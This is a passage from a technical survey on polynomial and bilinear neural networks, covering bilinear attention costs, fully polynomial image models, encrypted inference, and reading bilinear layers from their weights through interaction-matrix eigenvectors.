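2. Add the tables together. In a language model, where a token may use only itself and earlier tokens, keep a running total.
3. For each token i, multiply qᵢ ⊗ q′ᵢ by the total to get the output.

The new order takes about 2nd³ multiplications, compared with 2n²d for softmax attention, so it takes fewer when n is greater than d². With d = 128, a common size, this happens for texts longer than 16,384 tokens. At a million tokens, the new order takes about 61 times fewer multiplications. At 1,024 tokens it takes 16 times more, so computing the weights directly is better.

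Bilinear attention also limits which patterns of attention are possible. Before the model blocks attention to later tokens, its weights form an n × n matrix that is the product of an n × d² matrix and a d² × n matrix, so its rank is at most d². In a text with more than d² tokens, the d²-dimensional key vectors cannot all be linearly independent, so the weight on at least one token is a fixed linear combination of the weights on the others, whatever the query. With softmax, the matrix can have rank n. The limit begins at the same text length as the saving.

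### The cost in a language model

The informal experiment with four models of about 500 million parameters, described in the previous section, also tested bilinear attention. Reaching a loss of 3.0 took about 4% more training batches with bilinear attention than with softmax attention. The second set of queries and keys also increased the number of parameters by about 10%.

If the computation per batch grows in proportion to the parameters, the two increases together come to about 14%. This is close to the pessimistic end of the author's estimate, which ranges from 15% worse than softmax attention to 10% better. The optimistic end assumes untested improvements, such as faster code and better-designed polynomial attention. In practice, softmax attention ran much faster because it had a specialized kernel. The author excluded this difference by counting batches instead of time.

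A 4% difference in one comparison is weak evidence. The comparison used a single loss threshold, so it cannot show whether the gap grows with further training. The experiment also did not test tasks that require finding one detail in a long text, where weaker selectivity would probably matter most. The models were not fully polynomial, because they still normalized the queries and keys and used RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm that divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries.

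### A fourth power in image models

APolyNeXt, an image network by Wang and colleagues, uses attention in its last two stages and replaces the exponential in softmax with a higher power. It computes (s·QKᵀ + 1)^p entry by entry, where p is 4 and s is a number between 0 and 1 learned for each attention head. It then divides each row by its sum, so the weights are positive and sum to one, as in softmax.

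Putting softmax back lowered the accuracy of the smallest model by 0.1 points, a difference small enough to be noise. Changing the power from p = 4 also had little effect, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points with p = 3 and by 0.1 with p = 5. Odd powers can produce negative weights, which may be why neither did better than the fourth power.

Replacing the attention module with a standard one lowered the score by 1.3 points, although the standard version had fewer heads to keep the computation equal. The original module also uses one projection for both queries and keys, and applies small convolutions to the queries, keys and values. Wang and colleagues conclude that these features contribute more than the choice between a power and an exponential.

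This is good evidence that image recognition doesn't need the exponential, but it may not carry over to language. APolyNeXt applies attention to at most 196 positions in a standard-size image, whereas a language model may have to pick out one token among many thousands. The fourth power also makes the linear-time method impractical. With 32 entries per key, the longer vectors would need 58,905 entries each, one for every product of up to four of the 32 entries.

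### Averages fixed after training

The row sums in APolyNeXt and the LayerNorm in both kinds of PolyNeXt still require division. Wang and colleagues removed these divisions by using averages collected during training, as batch normalization does. The mean and standard deviation are computed from the current batch of images during training, but the trained network uses their stored averages, so the step becomes ax + b with fixed a and b.

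Ordinary batch normalization keeps separate statistics for each channel. The version in PolyNeXt averages over all channels at each position in the image, which is closer to LayerNorm. It also learns one scale and shift per channel and another per position. For the row sums, the network stores an average for each attention head and each position. With these changes, attention is a polynomial of degree nine in its input, because the fourth power of a score contains eight input factors and the value adds one. Because the network stores numbers for each position, once trained it works at only one image size.

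| Network | Parameters | With LayerNorm | Fully polynomial | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONet-T | 10.3 million | 77.0% | 77.7% | +0.7 |
| DTTN-S | 12.3 million | 79.4% | 77.2% | −2.2 |
| CPolyNeXt-T | 6.4 million | 80.2% | 78.3% | −1.9 |
| APolyNeXt-T | 6.5 million | 80.9% | 78.0% | −2.9 |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 26 million | 83.9% | 82.7% | −1.2 |

Compared with standard networks of similar size, the fully polynomial CPolyNeXt-S scores 0.3 points below ConvFormer-S18 and 0.6 points above the older ConvNeXt-T. It also leads MONet-T, the best earlier fully polynomial network, by 5.0 points, a result Wang and colleagues emphasize, but it has 2.5 times as many parameters. The smaller CPolyNeXt-T is a fairer comparison. It beats MONet-T by only 0.6 points, though with fewer parameters and less than half the computation.

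Removing LayerNorm hurt attention more than convolution. APolyNeXt-T is 0.7 points ahead of CPolyNeXt-T with LayerNorm but 0.3 points behind without it. Wang and colleagues attribute most of APolyNeXt-T's loss to the stored row sums. This is plausible, since a row's sum depends on how many parts of the particular image resemble the query, which an average over many images cannot reflect.

The drops in the table may overstate the cost of removing LayerNorm, because the fully polynomial versions of PolyNeXt also used different training settings. The two small ones, for example, had no dropout. Training time matters too. Nie found that DTTN-S without LayerNorm was 5.6 points behind after 90 passes through the data but only 2.2 points behind after 300, so part of LayerNorm's benefit is faster learning. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gap was between 0.4 and 0.8 points for the three sizes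 of DTTN. (Nie gives the largest gain as 1.8 points, but the accuracies, 85.6% and 86.4%, differ by 0.8.)

Replacing LayerNorm with stored averages also removes its protection against unusual inputs. If an input produces values three times as large as normal, a stored average leaves them that large, and multiplying two of them gives a result nine times as large as normal. The scores above are for ordinary photographs, and Wang and colleagues report no tests of the fully polynomial versions on their damaged or unfamiliar images.

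### Whether RMSNorm fits in a tensor network

A tensor network is a set of tensors joined by summing over shared indices. A fully polynomial network can be written as one in which the input appears many times. According to the write-up of the 500-million-parameter experiment, RMSNorm can also be treated as part of a tensor network, even though it divides by a square root. The write-up doesn't include an argument for this claim, but the claim holds in a limited sense for a bilinear layer.

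RMSNorm replaces x by x/r, where r² is the average of the squared entries of x. Both factors of the bilinear layer contain x/r, so

P((Wx/r) ⊙ (Vx/r)) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))/r².

The square root has disappeared, so the layer is a ratio of two polynomials. The numerator and r² are both quadratics with fixed coefficients, so each can be written as a tensor network. For a given input, dividing by r² scales every output by the same factor, so it doesn't change how much each pair of inputs contributes relative to the others.

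This depends on every term containing an even number of normalized factors. If the model appends the constant 1 after normalizing, the layer also produces terms such as x₁/r, which bring back the square root. Bilinear attention has the same problem, because token j appears in two keys and one value, so its contribution contains 1/r³. Leaving the values unnormalized would fix that, but each token would still have its own r, and a single fraction for the sum over 1,000 tokens would need a denominator of degree about 2,000. Normalizing the queries and keys separately, as the experiment did, introduces further square roots that don't pair up, and the experiment's author acknowledges that this step doesn't fit in a tensor network.

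RMSNorm is therefore easier to analyse than softmax, but a network with RMSNorm is still not a polynomial. Methods that need fixed polynomial coefficients would have to be extended to ratios, and running the network on encrypted data would still require approximating the division.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty in a small language model with 2.9 million parameters. It has two layers of bilinear attention, no feed-forward sublayers and only one normalization step, just before it computes the scores for the next token. This step divides every token's vector by the same number, calculated from the first token's vector. Because the first token can attend only to itself, that number depends only on which of the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary comes first. Everything before the step is a polynomial, and the step doesn't change which next token scores highest. Nobody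 has shown that a large language model would train well with so little normalization.

### Encrypted image recognition

Some private systems avoid polynomials by having the user's computer help with each ReLU. Garimella and colleagues give the cost of a common protocol for this as 17.5 kilobytes of storage and communication per ReLU, which comes to hundreds of gigabytes for one image in a large network. They tried to replace every ReLU with a polynomial of low degree in four ways:

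- Use the Taylor approximation of ReLU, which is just x/2 and makes the network nearly useless.
- Fit a polynomial of degree two to nine to ReLU over a chosen range, and put it into the trained network.
- Replace ReLU with x², and train the new network one layer at a time to imitate the original.
- Do the same, but first rescale the inputs to each square with their minimum and maximum. Training calculates these from the data and stores moving averages for later use.

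The table shows the accuracy of the last three methods for some of the networks.

| Network and dataset | ReLU | Fitted polynomial | Squares | Squares with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 8.5% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 1.0% | failed to train | 65.2% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 90.5% | failed to train | 56.9% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 25.8% | failed to train | 0.9% |

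Squares alone worked in networks of up to 11 layers. Rescaling made every network trainable, but values grew out of control again when the trained networks ran with the stored minimum and maximum. With the true minimum and maximum of each input, the values in ResNet18 stayed close to those of the original. This doesn't solve the problem, because a server that could calculate a maximum on encrypted data could also calculate ReLU. The failure was not universal, since the fitted polynomial lowered ResNet32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.2 points.

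PolyNeXt also relies on stored statistics, and it works at far greater depth. It uses means and standard deviations, which are less sensitive to single extreme values than minimums and maximums are, and it limits how much each sublayer can change its input. It was also trained directly on its task, not to imitate a ReLU network. Any of these differences could explain its success, and no experiment has separated their effects. Polynomial activation functions have improved too. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) reports accurate training in deep networks without the runaway values that made Sisyphus fail.

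Nobody has yet run PolyNeXt on encrypted images, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. Its depth will make this difficult, since each of the 65 blocks in CPolyNeXt-S has two products, for a total of about 130 multiplications in sequence. Approximating activation functions doesn't necessarily take fewer, however. One method that Garimella and colleagues cite uses polynomials of degree 29, which take at least five multiplications in sequence, so ConvFormer-S18 would need at least 180 if it had one such polynomial in each of its 36 sublayers.

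### Encrypted language models

*PowerSoftmax* (Zimerman, Adir and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest polynomial language model in this literature, with 1.4 billion parameters and 32 layers. It replaces the exponential in softmax with an even power p, so the weight on token j is xⱼ^p divided by the sum of xᵢ^p over all tokens, where xᵢ is the score of token i. The weights are positive and sum to one, but a score of −3 gets the same weight as a score of 3. APolyNeXt uses nearly the same formula. The main difference is that, when the model runs, APolyNeXt's fully polynomial version uses a stored average for the division, while PowerSoftmax calculates a polynomial approximation of the division for each input.

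The approximation uses Goldschmidt's algorithm. To find 1/a for a number a between 0 and 2, let e = 1 − a and multiply (1 + e)(1 + e²)(1 + e⁴) and so on. For a = 0.5, three factors give 1.992, close to the true value of 2. For a = 0.01, it takes nine factors to get within 1% of the true value. A wide range of possible sums therefore requires many multiplications in sequence, and most of the method is designed to keep the range narrow:

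1. Add a small constant, such as 0.001, to the sum so that it never gets too close to zero.
2. Train the model with the new attention. During this stage, divide the scores by their largest absolute value to prevent overflow, which hardly changes the weights.
3. Train it further with a penalty on large inputs to the remaining non-polynomial operations. The division by the largest score can then be dropped.
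4. Replace the division, LayerNorm and activation functions with polynomials that are accurate over the narrower range. Use the mean of the powers instead of their sum, so that the range doesn't grow with the length of the text. The server may know the length, so dividing by it needs no approximation.

Zimerman and colleagues describe an earlier model, with about 100 million parameters, as the first fully polynomial transformer. They report that the new models reason and learn from examples in the prompt about as well as standard transformers of the same size. They can also avoid training from scratch by adapting a standard model to the new attention with a short period of further training.

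This is the strongest evidence that a language model of useful size can run with additions and multiplications alone. But the model is trained with activation functions and LayerNorm, which are only later replaced with approximations, so it doesn't show that products could replace them from the start. The approximations are also reliable only within the range enforced during training, and an unusual text could push values outside it. The model is no easier to interpret from its weights than a standard transformer with the same layers, because its polynomials have a high degree and were chosen to imitate the functions they replaced.

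## Reading one bilinear layer from its weights

Each output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic function of the input, which researchers can split into separate parts. Models with bilinear layers have a slightly higher loss than those with SwiGLU. In small image classifiers, many of the parts look like pieces of the objects in the images. In language models with several layers, researchers have mostly needed directions learned from data before they could interpret the weights.

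### Contributions from pairs

Sharkey objected to ReLU layers because one has to run them to learn which hidden units switch on. The underlying difference between layer types is how they combine the parts of an input. In a linear layer, each part contributes to the output independently of the others. In a ReLU layer, one part's contribution can depend on all the others at once. A bilinear layer falls between the two because the parts of the input interact only in pairs.

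Suppose three parts of an input add 1, 1 and −1 to the weighted sum inside a hidden unit. The table compares a ReLU unit with one that squares its weighted sum, which is a bilinear unit with W = V.

| Parts present | Weighted sum | ReLU | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First and third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
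| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the square, the last row can be calculated from the others by adding the outputs for the three pairs and subtracting those for the three single parts, which gives 4 − 3 = 1. The same calculation for ReLU gives 2 − 2 = 0, but the true output is 1. The responses to single parts and pairs determine a bilinear layer's output for any input, however many parts the input has.

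Language models may represent far more features (directions with a recognizable meaning, such as "this word is a negation") than they have hidden units, perhaps too many to list. Sharkey hopes that people might instead learn from a bilinear layer's weights how it builds its features from pairs of simpler ones, much as a programmer can understand a program from its code without listing everything it can do. Sharkey's note contains no experiments and leaves open whether this works.

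### The tensor and the interaction matrix

Multiplying out one output of the layer P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) gives the coefficient of each pair. Output k is

yₖ = Σₐ Pₖₐ (Σᵢ Wₐᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ Vₐⱼxⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, with Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ Pₖₐ Wₐᵢ Vₐⱼ.

The numbers Bₖᵢⱼ form a tensor with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs. The hidden-unit index a is summed over, so it doesn't appear in the tensor. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the tensor has about 134 million entries, while the three matrices together have only 3.1 million. People therefore usually study one output at a time.

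That output can be any weighted sum of the layer's outputs. For a vector of weights u, let M be the sum of the matrices Bₖ, each multiplied by uₖ. The output is then xᵀMx.

Only the symmetric part of M affects xᵀMx. M is the sum of a symmetric matrix, Q = ½(M + Mᵀ), and a matrix that changes sign when transposed, A = ½(M − Mᵀ). Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, and therefore xᵀAx = 0. Q is the interaction matrix. It averages the coefficients of xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ, which are the same product.

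For example, a hidden unit with weights (−1, 2) in W and (0, 2) in V has

- M with rows (0, −2) and (0, 4), and
- Q with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 4).

Both give 4x₂² − 2x₁x₂, which is −2 for the input (3, 1).

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal. Swapping W and V or reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not Q, so Q depends only on the function the layer computes. Researchers can therefore compare layers without choosing test inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared a single bilinear layer at different points in its training on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division). Accuracy on new sums jumped from chance to perfect, but the tensors kept changing well after that and settled only near the end of training.

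### Splitting the matrix into eigenvectors

An interaction matrix can still have hundreds of thousands of entries. A standard theorem says that every symmetric matrix with d rows has d perpendicular vectors of length one, called eigenvectors, and d real numbers, called eigenvalues, for which

Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and therefore xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)².

Each term is the squared dot product of the input with one eigenvector vᵢ, multiplied by the eigenvalue λᵢ. No term combines different eigenvectors, so the layer's output is a sum of separate contributions. Because the dot product is squared, flipping the sign of an eigenvector has no effect, and the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the term raises or lowers the output.

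If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few terms may be enough to approximate Q. Keeping the k terms with the eigenvalues largest in absolute value gives the rank-k matrix closest to Q. This may not be the best approximation on real inputs, because a term with a small eigenvalue can still matter if those inputs overlap strongly with its eigenvector.

The product x₁x₂ is a useful small case. When both inputs are 0 or 1, it computes AND, since it is 1 only if both are 1. Its interaction matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. Writing out the two terms gives

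x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

At (2, 3), this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6, as it should be.

| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (2, −3) | 0.25 | −6.25 | −6 |

A single input activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions to the output cancel. When both inputs are positive, they reinforce each other in the positive term and partly cancel in the negative one. Neither eigenvector computes AND alone, so anyone who looked only at the positive one would wrongly conclude that x₁ is enough to raise the output.

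### Strokes in a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues applied this method to small classifiers of handwritten digits. A linear map turns the pixels into a vector, one bilinear layer processes it, and another linear map computes a score for each digit. Using the weights for a digit's score as u gives that digit's interaction matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix can be mapped back to pixels, producing an image with positive and negative regions.

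For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly match features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be. In a classifier for pictures of clothing, the top eigenvectors respond to edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Pearce and colleagues judged images of these eigenvectors by eye and report no test of whether the images help other people predict the classifier's answers.

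A few eigenvectors are enough to classify digits almost as accurately as the full set. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept 10 of 300 eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy. In their later paper, keeping only a handful reduced accuracy by 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors are also similar when training starts from different random weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction).

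The clarity of the images depends on training. Without regularization, the eigenvectors put large weights on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise during training removed this pattern and raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the images cleaner still but brought accuracy back to where it had started. In the later paper by Pearce and colleagues, measurements in an appendix show that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. This contradicts their statement that noise reduces the number.

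Looking at eigenvectors one at a time can mislead, as in the AND example. In one classifier, the images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect that a negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image cancels that response. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the classifier got the answer right only because the negative ones lowered the score for 5 the least.

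Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, repeated the experiment with a mild activation function on one factor. The function leaves small numbers almost unchanged, and its output never exceeds 2 in size. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, and no similarity fell below 0.5. This suggests that the method still works when a layer is close to bilinear, although the eigenvectors no longer give the exact output. On the clothing pictures, two-layer networks reached 84.6% accuracy with bilinear layers, 86.2% with the new function and 86.8% with SwiGLU. On digits, all the layers they tested scored between 97.7% and 97.9%.

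### Testing the eigenvectors

A pattern can look meaningful but have little to do with how a network works, so Pearce and colleagues tried the method on a task with a known answer. The task came from a 2023 challenge to work out how an image classifier assigned its labels. The hidden rule was to answer "true" if the image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with light and dark reversed. Earlier researchers had worked out the rule from a conventional network, but they needed the dataset and a hint.

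The method doesn't work on that network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same task. They decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" scores and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target. The target matches the eigenvector's positive region, and the target's negative matches the negative region. Because the overlap is squared, both count toward "true". The layer's bias set the threshold. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularization.

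This is a success, but on a favorable case. The rule is nearly the square of one weighted sum, which a bilinear layer can represent with a single eigenvector, and Pearce and colleagues already knew the rule before they looked for it in the weights. Recovering a rule with many conditions, or one that nobody knows, would be a harder test.

Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, which are fixed patterns that make a network misclassify the images they are added to. To push the classifier towards a digit, they calculated a mask that overlaps with one of that digit's eigenvectors and with none of the others in a selected set. They didn't use the eigenvector itself as the mask because it may overlap with eigenvectors for other digits. For the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, the mask (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the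 second.

The mask for 3 doesn't look like a 3, but it lowered accuracy more than randomly scrambled versions of itself and made the classifier answer 3 more often. For a classifier trained without regularization, a mask confined to the edge of the image was enough to do this, because the eigenvectors had large weights there. Pearce and colleagues built the masks without running the classifier, although they used data to decide which edge pixels were rarely active. These results are better evidence than images of the eigenvectors alone, because they show that the eigenvectors affect the classifier's decisions.

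If the parts of a layer are independent, it might also be possible to remove one behavior without damaging others. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that they could remove chosen behaviors more selectively from bilinear networks than from ReLU networks on algebraic tasks such as modular arithmetic. They also derived equations in which each part of the interaction matrix is learned at its own rate, independently of the rest. The derivation assumes that the learned parts already line up with those of the correct matrix, so it doesn't explain how they come to line up. Nema and colleagues limit their claim to problems with this kind of algebraic structure and do not recommend bilinear layers as a general replacement.

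### "Not good" in a language model

Unlike the ten outputs of a digit classifier, which have obvious meanings, the hundreds of outputs of a layer in the middle of a language model need not mean anything individually. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to express each of a network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

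The language model was a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which 30 could be active at once. Combining the features with the tensor gives each output feature a coefficient for every pair of input features.

Pearce and colleagues examined a feature they call "not good". It is active on words such as "not" and "never", and it makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. Its largest interactions are between input features that respond to negations and input features that make negative words such as "bad" more likely. Neither kind has much effect alone. When both are present, the layer shifts its prediction from a negative word to a positive one, for example from "bad" to "good" after "not".

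The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. They have nearly the same size and opposite signs, as in the AND example. Suppose that a and b measure the amounts of negation and negative sentiment along two perpendicular directions, and that the eigenvectors are exactly their sum and difference. The two terms then add up to

0.62(a + b)²/2 − 0.66(a − b)²/2 = 1.28ab − 0.02(a² + b²).

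The product ab dominates, and the terms with only a or only b nearly vanish. A negative-sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation activates the positive one more strongly. The real features fit this description only approximately, but it explains the pattern that Pearce and colleagues found.

The approximation from the two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 when only the cases where the feature is active are counted. It therefore accounts for about 44% of the variation across all cases and 58% across the active ones. The AND-like product is a large part of what the layer computes for this feature, but much remains unexplained.

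### Bilinear convolutions in a maze-solving agent

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They started from a simplified version of IMPALA, a convolutional network for playing games, and replaced each convolution followed by ReLU with the product of two convolutions. The network kept max pooling, so products were not its only nonlinearity. On the easy versions of four ProcGen games, the bilinear agent earned about as much reward as the ReLU agent, and sometimes more.

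A convolution applies the same weights to every small patch of the image, so its interaction matrix describes pairs of values within a patch. Oozeer and colleagues call the matrix's eigenvectors eigenfilters. They studied an agent that plays a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and removed eigenfilters to see which ones the agent needed.

The agent still solved nearly 100% of the mazes with only one eigenvector per action in the last fully connected layer, even though many other eigenvalues were far from zero. This is the study's clearest evidence that a few eigenvectors can be enough, but the tests used only 20 mazes, so each failure would lower the success rate by five percentage points.

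The results for the convolutions are weaker. Keeping two eigenfilters per output channel fully restored performance, but this discards nothing, because each channel is the product of two weighted sums and so has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. The agent could also solve mazes without the last convolutional layer, though it took more steps, so a test on that layer reveals little about how the agent navigates.

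To look for a cheese detector in the weights, Oozeer and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the network's internal values, on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one position and 2,000 with none. They split the probe into components and used the strongest as the output direction for the preceding convolution. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded elsewhere. The top negative eigenfilter reduced the responses elsewhere while leaving most of the response to the cheese. This matches the cancellation in the other examples, but the strongest component accounted for only 30% of the probe's variance, and it took 16 components to reach 90%.

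Oozeer and colleagues also report that they had great difficulty interpreting the eigenvectors without data. Looking at the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly often didn't help either.

### How much comes from the weights alone

The phrase "interpretable from the weights" covers several steps, and some of them need data.

| Step | Digit classifier | One-layer language model | Six-layer language model |
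|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an output | weights for a digit | weights for a word | autoencoder trained on about 150 million tokens |
| Calculate the eigenvectors | weights | weights | weights |
| Work out what they mean | look at them as images | read texts that activate them | compare them with the autoencoder's features |

The one-layer language model comes from *Weight-based Decomposition*. Each word has its own input vector, so some of the model's behavior can be read from its weights without running it on text. Pearce and colleagues looked for pairs of words that make an opening quotation mark more likely. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest coefficients were for pairs of a verb such as "say" or "whisper" and a comma or colon. Attention brings in the verb, but the calculation leaves out how strongly the head attends to it, which depends on the text.

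The eigenvectors of the same model were harder to interpret. At first, those for "swim" captured grammar that applies to any verb, so Pearce and colleagues subtracted the average of nine other verbs from the output direction. One eigenvector then responded to sea animals and another to water people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. The strongest positive eigenvector mixed two contexts, "love to" and putting on clothes, which could lead to "swim" and "swimsuit" respectively.

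For deeper models, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on autoencoders, and therefore on a dataset. They argue that other methods use data twice, to find the features and again to estimate how the features interact, usually with approximations that may fail on unfamiliar inputs. In a bilinear layer, the interactions follow exactly from the weights once the features are known. This advantage applies only to the second step. If the training data contains no examples of some behavior, the autoencoder may have no feature for it, and nobody would know which output to examine.

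Pearce and colleagues also offer a way to choose outputs without data. The method rearranges the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then finds the output directions with the largest coefficients. In a digit classifier, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. They found this no easier to interpret than the digits themselves, and did not report trying the method on a language model.

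Autoencoder features overlap because a space with 512 dimensions has no room for 2,048 perpendicular directions. As a result, some pairs can have large coefficients even if they never occur together. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar problem with weights between features in ordinary networks, and suggests learning a mask to separate "real weights" from "interference weights". The choice of features also isn't unique. Pearce and Sharkey helped write a 2025 paper on this problem, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, according to the bibliography ML Anthology.

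Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the "not good" circuit. Their project page, *Bilinear Decomposition*, explains that the 2024 work was mostly meant to show that the method is interpretable, not to produce concrete findings. For the 2025 paper, they also measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate many features in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. The 0.76 for "not good" is therefore ordinary. The circuit was unusual because people could explain it, and Pearce and colleagues do not estimate how many others they could explain as well.

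These correlations depend heavily on how long the autoencoder trains. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the output of the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
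| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The layer's weights were the same in every row, so a low correlation may reflect a poorly trained autoencoder rather than a complicated layer. Pearce and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the features are converging. This is plausible because the autoencoder's training doesn't use the layer's weights or directly favor outputs with few large eigenvalues. But the correlation was still rising at the end, while reconstruction error, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, had hardly changed. Using that error to decide when to stop training could have ended it far too early.

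Even with perfect output directions, the eigenvectors may not match the concepts a layer uses, because eigenvectors are always perpendicular to each other and concepts don't have to be. Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) stand for two concepts. The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so neither matches a concept. If a and b were perpendicular, the two eigenvalues would be equal, and any other perpendicular pair in the same plane would also be eigenvectors.

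Pearce and colleagues expect this to matter more in language than in digit recognition, because any one text contains only a few of the many things a model can represent. They compare language to a dataset in which each digit occupies one quarter of the image, so a single eigenvector could contain four unrelated patterns. They propose analysing which eigenvectors are often active together, or replacing the eigendecomposition with dictionary learning to look for a larger set of directions that need not be perpendicular.

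Later work on bilinear autoencoders, whose features are quadratic in the activations, supports looking at directions in groups. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) warns that methods based purely on low rank can miss much of the structure, because a network's internal vectors usually spread over all their dimensions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that structures spanning several directions are common in language models. The individual directions it recovered varied, but the space they spanned was stable. Similarly, in the example with a and b, the eigenvectors miss both concepts but span the plane that contains them.

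## Reading a network of several bilinear layers from its weights

Each output of a bilinear layer has one interaction matrix, whose eigenvectors split the output into separate parts. A stack of bilinear layers is also a polynomial with fixed coefficients if no softmax or input-dependent normalization comes between the layers, but it has far too many coefficients to write out. Researchers can still calculate some properties of the whole polynomial from the weights, and have used such calculations to compress one small image classifier and to detect a planted behavior in another. Nobody appears to have explained a bilinear language model of useful size in this way.

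### Calculating with a polynomial without writing it out

Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer network on photographed house numbers. Each of its ten outputs is a degree-eight polynomial in 1,024 pixels, with about 3 × 10¹⁹ coefficients, but the network has only about 660,000 weights.

The layered structure makes these coefficients manageable. The third layer multiplies pairs of outputs from the second, which multiplies pairs of outputs from the first. Written out in full, the network is a tree with one copy of the third layer's tensor at the top, two copies of the second layer's below it, four copies of the first layer's below those, and eight copies of the input at the bottom. The copies in each row are identical, so we need to store only one tensor per layer. Storage therefore grows in proportion to the depth, even though the degree doubles with every layer.

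Some calculations also need only the small tensors. The most useful is the inner product of two polynomials, which is the sum of the products of their matching coefficients. It gives the norm of a polynomial (its overall size) and the angle between two polynomials. A hidden unit with weight vectors w and v has the coefficients wᵢvⱼ, and its inner product with a unit with weights w′ and v′ is (w·w′)(v·v′). With 1,000 inputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The linear-time version of bilinear attention uses the same identity.

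In a deeper layer, the weights multiply polynomials instead of raw inputs, so the calculation also needs the inner products between those polynomials. These form a matrix G. To compare two networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate G one layer at a time:

1. Start with G equal to the identity matrix, because the raw inputs are separate variables.
2. For every pair of hidden units, one from each network, calculate (wᵀGw′)(vᵀGv′) + (wᵀGv′)(vᵀGw′). The second term allows for the fact that swapping the two factors of a product doesn't change it.
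3. Multiply the resulting table by the two layers' output matrices. This gives G for the next layer.
4. After the last layer, add up the diagonal entries of G, which pair each output of one network with the same output of the other.

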